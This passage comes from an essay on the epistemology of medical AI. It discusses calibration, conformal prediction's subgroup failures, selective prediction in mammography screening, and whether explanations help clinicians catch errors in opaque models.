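The philosopher Jonathan Fuller therefore treats probabilities for single patients as credences, or degrees of belief. Devanesan replies that this doesn't solve the reference class problem. A doctor who knows only the rate in one group should match her belief to it, but if she knows the rates in several groups, calling the result a belief doesn't tell her how to combine them. He draws on Alan Hájek, who argued that every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem. As *Reviving Frequentism*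 (2021) explains, Hájek separates whether a correct reference class exists from whether anyone can know which it is, and he thinks the second question will always remain.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) is less worried. It argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. A risk estimate is calibrated for a group if, among members given a risk of 10%, about 10% have the disease. (Transpara's scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so they are not calibrated in this sense.)

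In the invented example, a risk estimate of 7% for every woman with a score of 10 would be calibrated overall in all three rows, but within both groups only in the first. If the second row were true, developers could correct the estimates to 2% for women with scars and 8.5% for the others.

Calibration of this kind can also show which of two models is wrong about a group. If one model gives 1,000 women an average risk of 2%, another gives the same women 10%, and 95 of them turn out to have cancer, the first model was wrong about that group. But if the models give different risks for just one woman, finding a tumour in her refutes neither.

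So calibration within groups is a good answer for a health service that can list the groups that matter and has enough patients in each, but a weaker one for an opaque model, whose errors may vary with something nobody has thought of, like the file format in Toronto.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction gives the clinician a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. Suppose a hospital has records of 99 past patients with known diagnoses, and the developers did not use these records to train the model. For each patient, the hospital calculates how poorly the model rated the correct diagnosis. It sorts these results from best to worst and takes the 90th as a cut-off. For a new patient, the model lists every diagnosis that it rates no worse than the cut-off. If she comes from the same population as the 99, the result for her correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any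 of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list has a 90% chance of including that diagnosis.

Like the argument for randomisation, this one works however the model reaches its outputs. But the 90% is an average over patients. Writing X for a patient's data, Y for her true diagnosis and C(X) for the list, the method guarantees that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 0.9.

A clinician would like the same guarantee given the data x of the patient in front of her:

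P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues note in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) that no method can provide this for every population without further assumptions.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. The lists of possible diagnoses met the overall target for including the right one, but they exceeded it for ordinary moles and fell short for melanoma, which is more dangerous to miss.

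Zhong and colleagues examined forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, where the method gives a range for each measurement instead of a list. Standard versions met the intended rate overall but fell below it for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. Groups with high genetic risk or severe disease were on average 6.1 percentage points below the intended rate, while demographic groups met it on average.

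Calibrating each group separately can make results worse if the group is small. With n patients to calibrate on, a range of finite width can be guaranteed to succeed at most n/(n + 1) of the time, so the limit with four patients is 80%. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate calibration lowered the success rate from 87% to 56%, against a target of 90%. Pooling data and setting a minimum width raised it to 91%, but made the ranges about 50% wider than the original ones. This illustrates the reference class problem, since a group narrow enough to resemble the patient may be too small to calibrate on. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a way to improve results for subgroups without knowing patients' sensitive traits, but the success rate is still an average and not a guarantee for each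 patient.

The guarantee also stops holding when the patients or images change. Mehrtens and colleagues found that it failed on tissue images from new clinics and held again after they recalibrated on 1,000 of the new images. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* similarly reports that, after recalibration on 1,000 images from an outside dataset, success rates on that dataset were 90.2% and 94.6%, against targets of 90% and 95%.

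A more basic limitation for breast screening is that there are only two possible answers, so a list containing both "cancer" and "no cancer" is always right but tells the reader nothing. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a tool could include the right answer for 90% of patients by giving 80% the right single answer and 10% both answers, or by giving 90% both answers. Lists can be unhelpful even when there are more options. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that they often contained diagnoses that experts considered unlikely.

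### Tools that decline to answer

Developers can also let the software answer only when its estimated uncertainty is low and send the other cases to a person. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch test on 41,469 stored screening examinations. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used half of them to set the thresholds and the other half to test the strategy. The software alone handled the 38% of cases classed as certain, and two radiologists read the rest. Cancer detection (6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000) and recalls were almost the same as with ordinary double reading. The software's AUC was 0.96 on the certain cases and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the method identified at least one group whose mammograms are hard to read.

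Verboom's team measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the model's probability of cancer is 50% and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 0% or 100%. Entropy detects borderline cases, but not necessarily unfamiliar ones. If a network gives a harmless scar a 98% probability of cancer, the entropy is low and the software classes the prediction as certain. The strategy missed one cancer that the original screening had found, an in situ cancer in a 52-year-old woman, and the software had classed its wrong answer as certain.

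Many errors also remained in other recent tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model misclassified 34 of 1,000 scans. The researchers' rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of them wrong. Reviewing those 18 is an efficient use of a specialist's time, but the software still issued the other 22 wrong answers.

Withholding more answers improves a model's results on the cases it does answer, but has drawbacks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68% to 85% when the model answered only the quarter of cases where it was most certain, but its sensitivity on those cases was still only 61%. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models*, leaving out 30% of cases cut the share of complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%, but two thirds of the omitted cases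 had tumours smaller than 5 ml. Until about a fifth of all cases had been left out, choosing them by low confidence worked no better than discarding scans in which the model had marked no tumour.

A tool that declines to answer some cases can be safer than one that always answers, provided somebody has time to handle the cases it declines. But a patient who gets an answer still knows only that answers of this kind are usually right.

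### Checking one output with an explanation

An explanation might help where uncertainty estimates fail. Suppose the second row of the invented table is true, and a radiologist sees a score of 10 for a woman with a scar. If an explanation shows that the score depends on the scar, the radiologist can place the woman in the group with a 2% risk.

For this to work, the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what produced the output. If it pointed to a harmless shadow beside the scar, the radiologist might become more confident in a false alarm. Holm defends simplified explanations by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand real gases although no gas fits it exactly. But physicists know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, while clinicians have no similar list of cases in which an explanation of a network goes wrong.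 The network may also go wrong in those cases.

Hatherley and colleagues concede that such explanations may not reliably expose shortcuts, but think they can still help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Researchers can check this by treating an explanation as a diagnostic test for error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the explanation looks odd to clinicians for 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the 900 correct ones. An output with an odd explanation has a 40% chance of being wrong (60 of 150), compared with 10% for all outputs and about 5% for those with normal explanations (40 of 850). If explanations looked odd equally often for right and wrong outputs, they would not help clinicians spot errors, however satisfying they were to read.

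Experiments with explanations have not been very encouraging so far. In the study of acute respiratory failure, Healthcare Dive reports that clinicians lost 11.3 percentage points of accuracy with the biased model and that explanations recovered only 2.3 of them, a gain that could be due to chance. With a normal model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 with them. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* found no significant change in how much clinicians relied on a model when they also saw explanations, though they became more confident. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians both accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. So explanations may help, but a hospital would need evidence for the particular kind it planned to use.

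### Whether the gap is wider for opaque models

A defender of the Validation View can say that all of this applies to the rest of medicine. Tonelli and Williamson (2020), in *Mechanisms in clinical practice*, observe that a trial said to show that aspirin works for headaches may have shown only that most of a selected group of young patients felt better. Many patients belong to several reference classes, and some belong to none because no trial would have enrolled them. The meaning of any test result also depends on who takes the test. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the software in the Aberdeen study flagged 1,345 examinations for an extra review on top of routine reading. These examinations yielded 11 additional cancers, only about 1 in 122, presumably because routine reading had already found the more obvious tumours.

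Tonelli and Williamson also provide the best material for the opposite view. They write that "guidelines do not tell you when the guidelines do not apply", but that knowledge of mechanisms may. Any doctor can see that guidelines for middle-aged people who fall are little use for a woman who has flown over the handlebars of her bicycle. The drug ivacaftor helps people with cystic fibrosis only if their cells carry some of the faulty protein to the surface, so doctors know that it is unlikely to help other patients on its own. With an opaque model, a patient as exceptional as the cyclist may look ordinary, because nobody knows which differences between patients affect the network.

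Doctors can also watch how a patient responds to a treatment, and can change a drug within weeks if it fails to lower her blood pressure. But a woman who is wrongly cleared at screening may get no sign of the mistake until she finds a lump.

The gap is therefore the same in kind for drugs, laboratory tests and software, but it can be wider for opaque software, depending on what other evidence the clinician has. MASAI's radiologists could look at the image themselves, and the policy that did well in the trial let them disagree with the software. The trial gives a radiologist good reason to take a score of 10 seriously, but not to believe it over what she can see. In the Dutch strategy, no radiologist would look at the examinations that the software classed as certain, so its average record would be nearly all the evidence available for those women.
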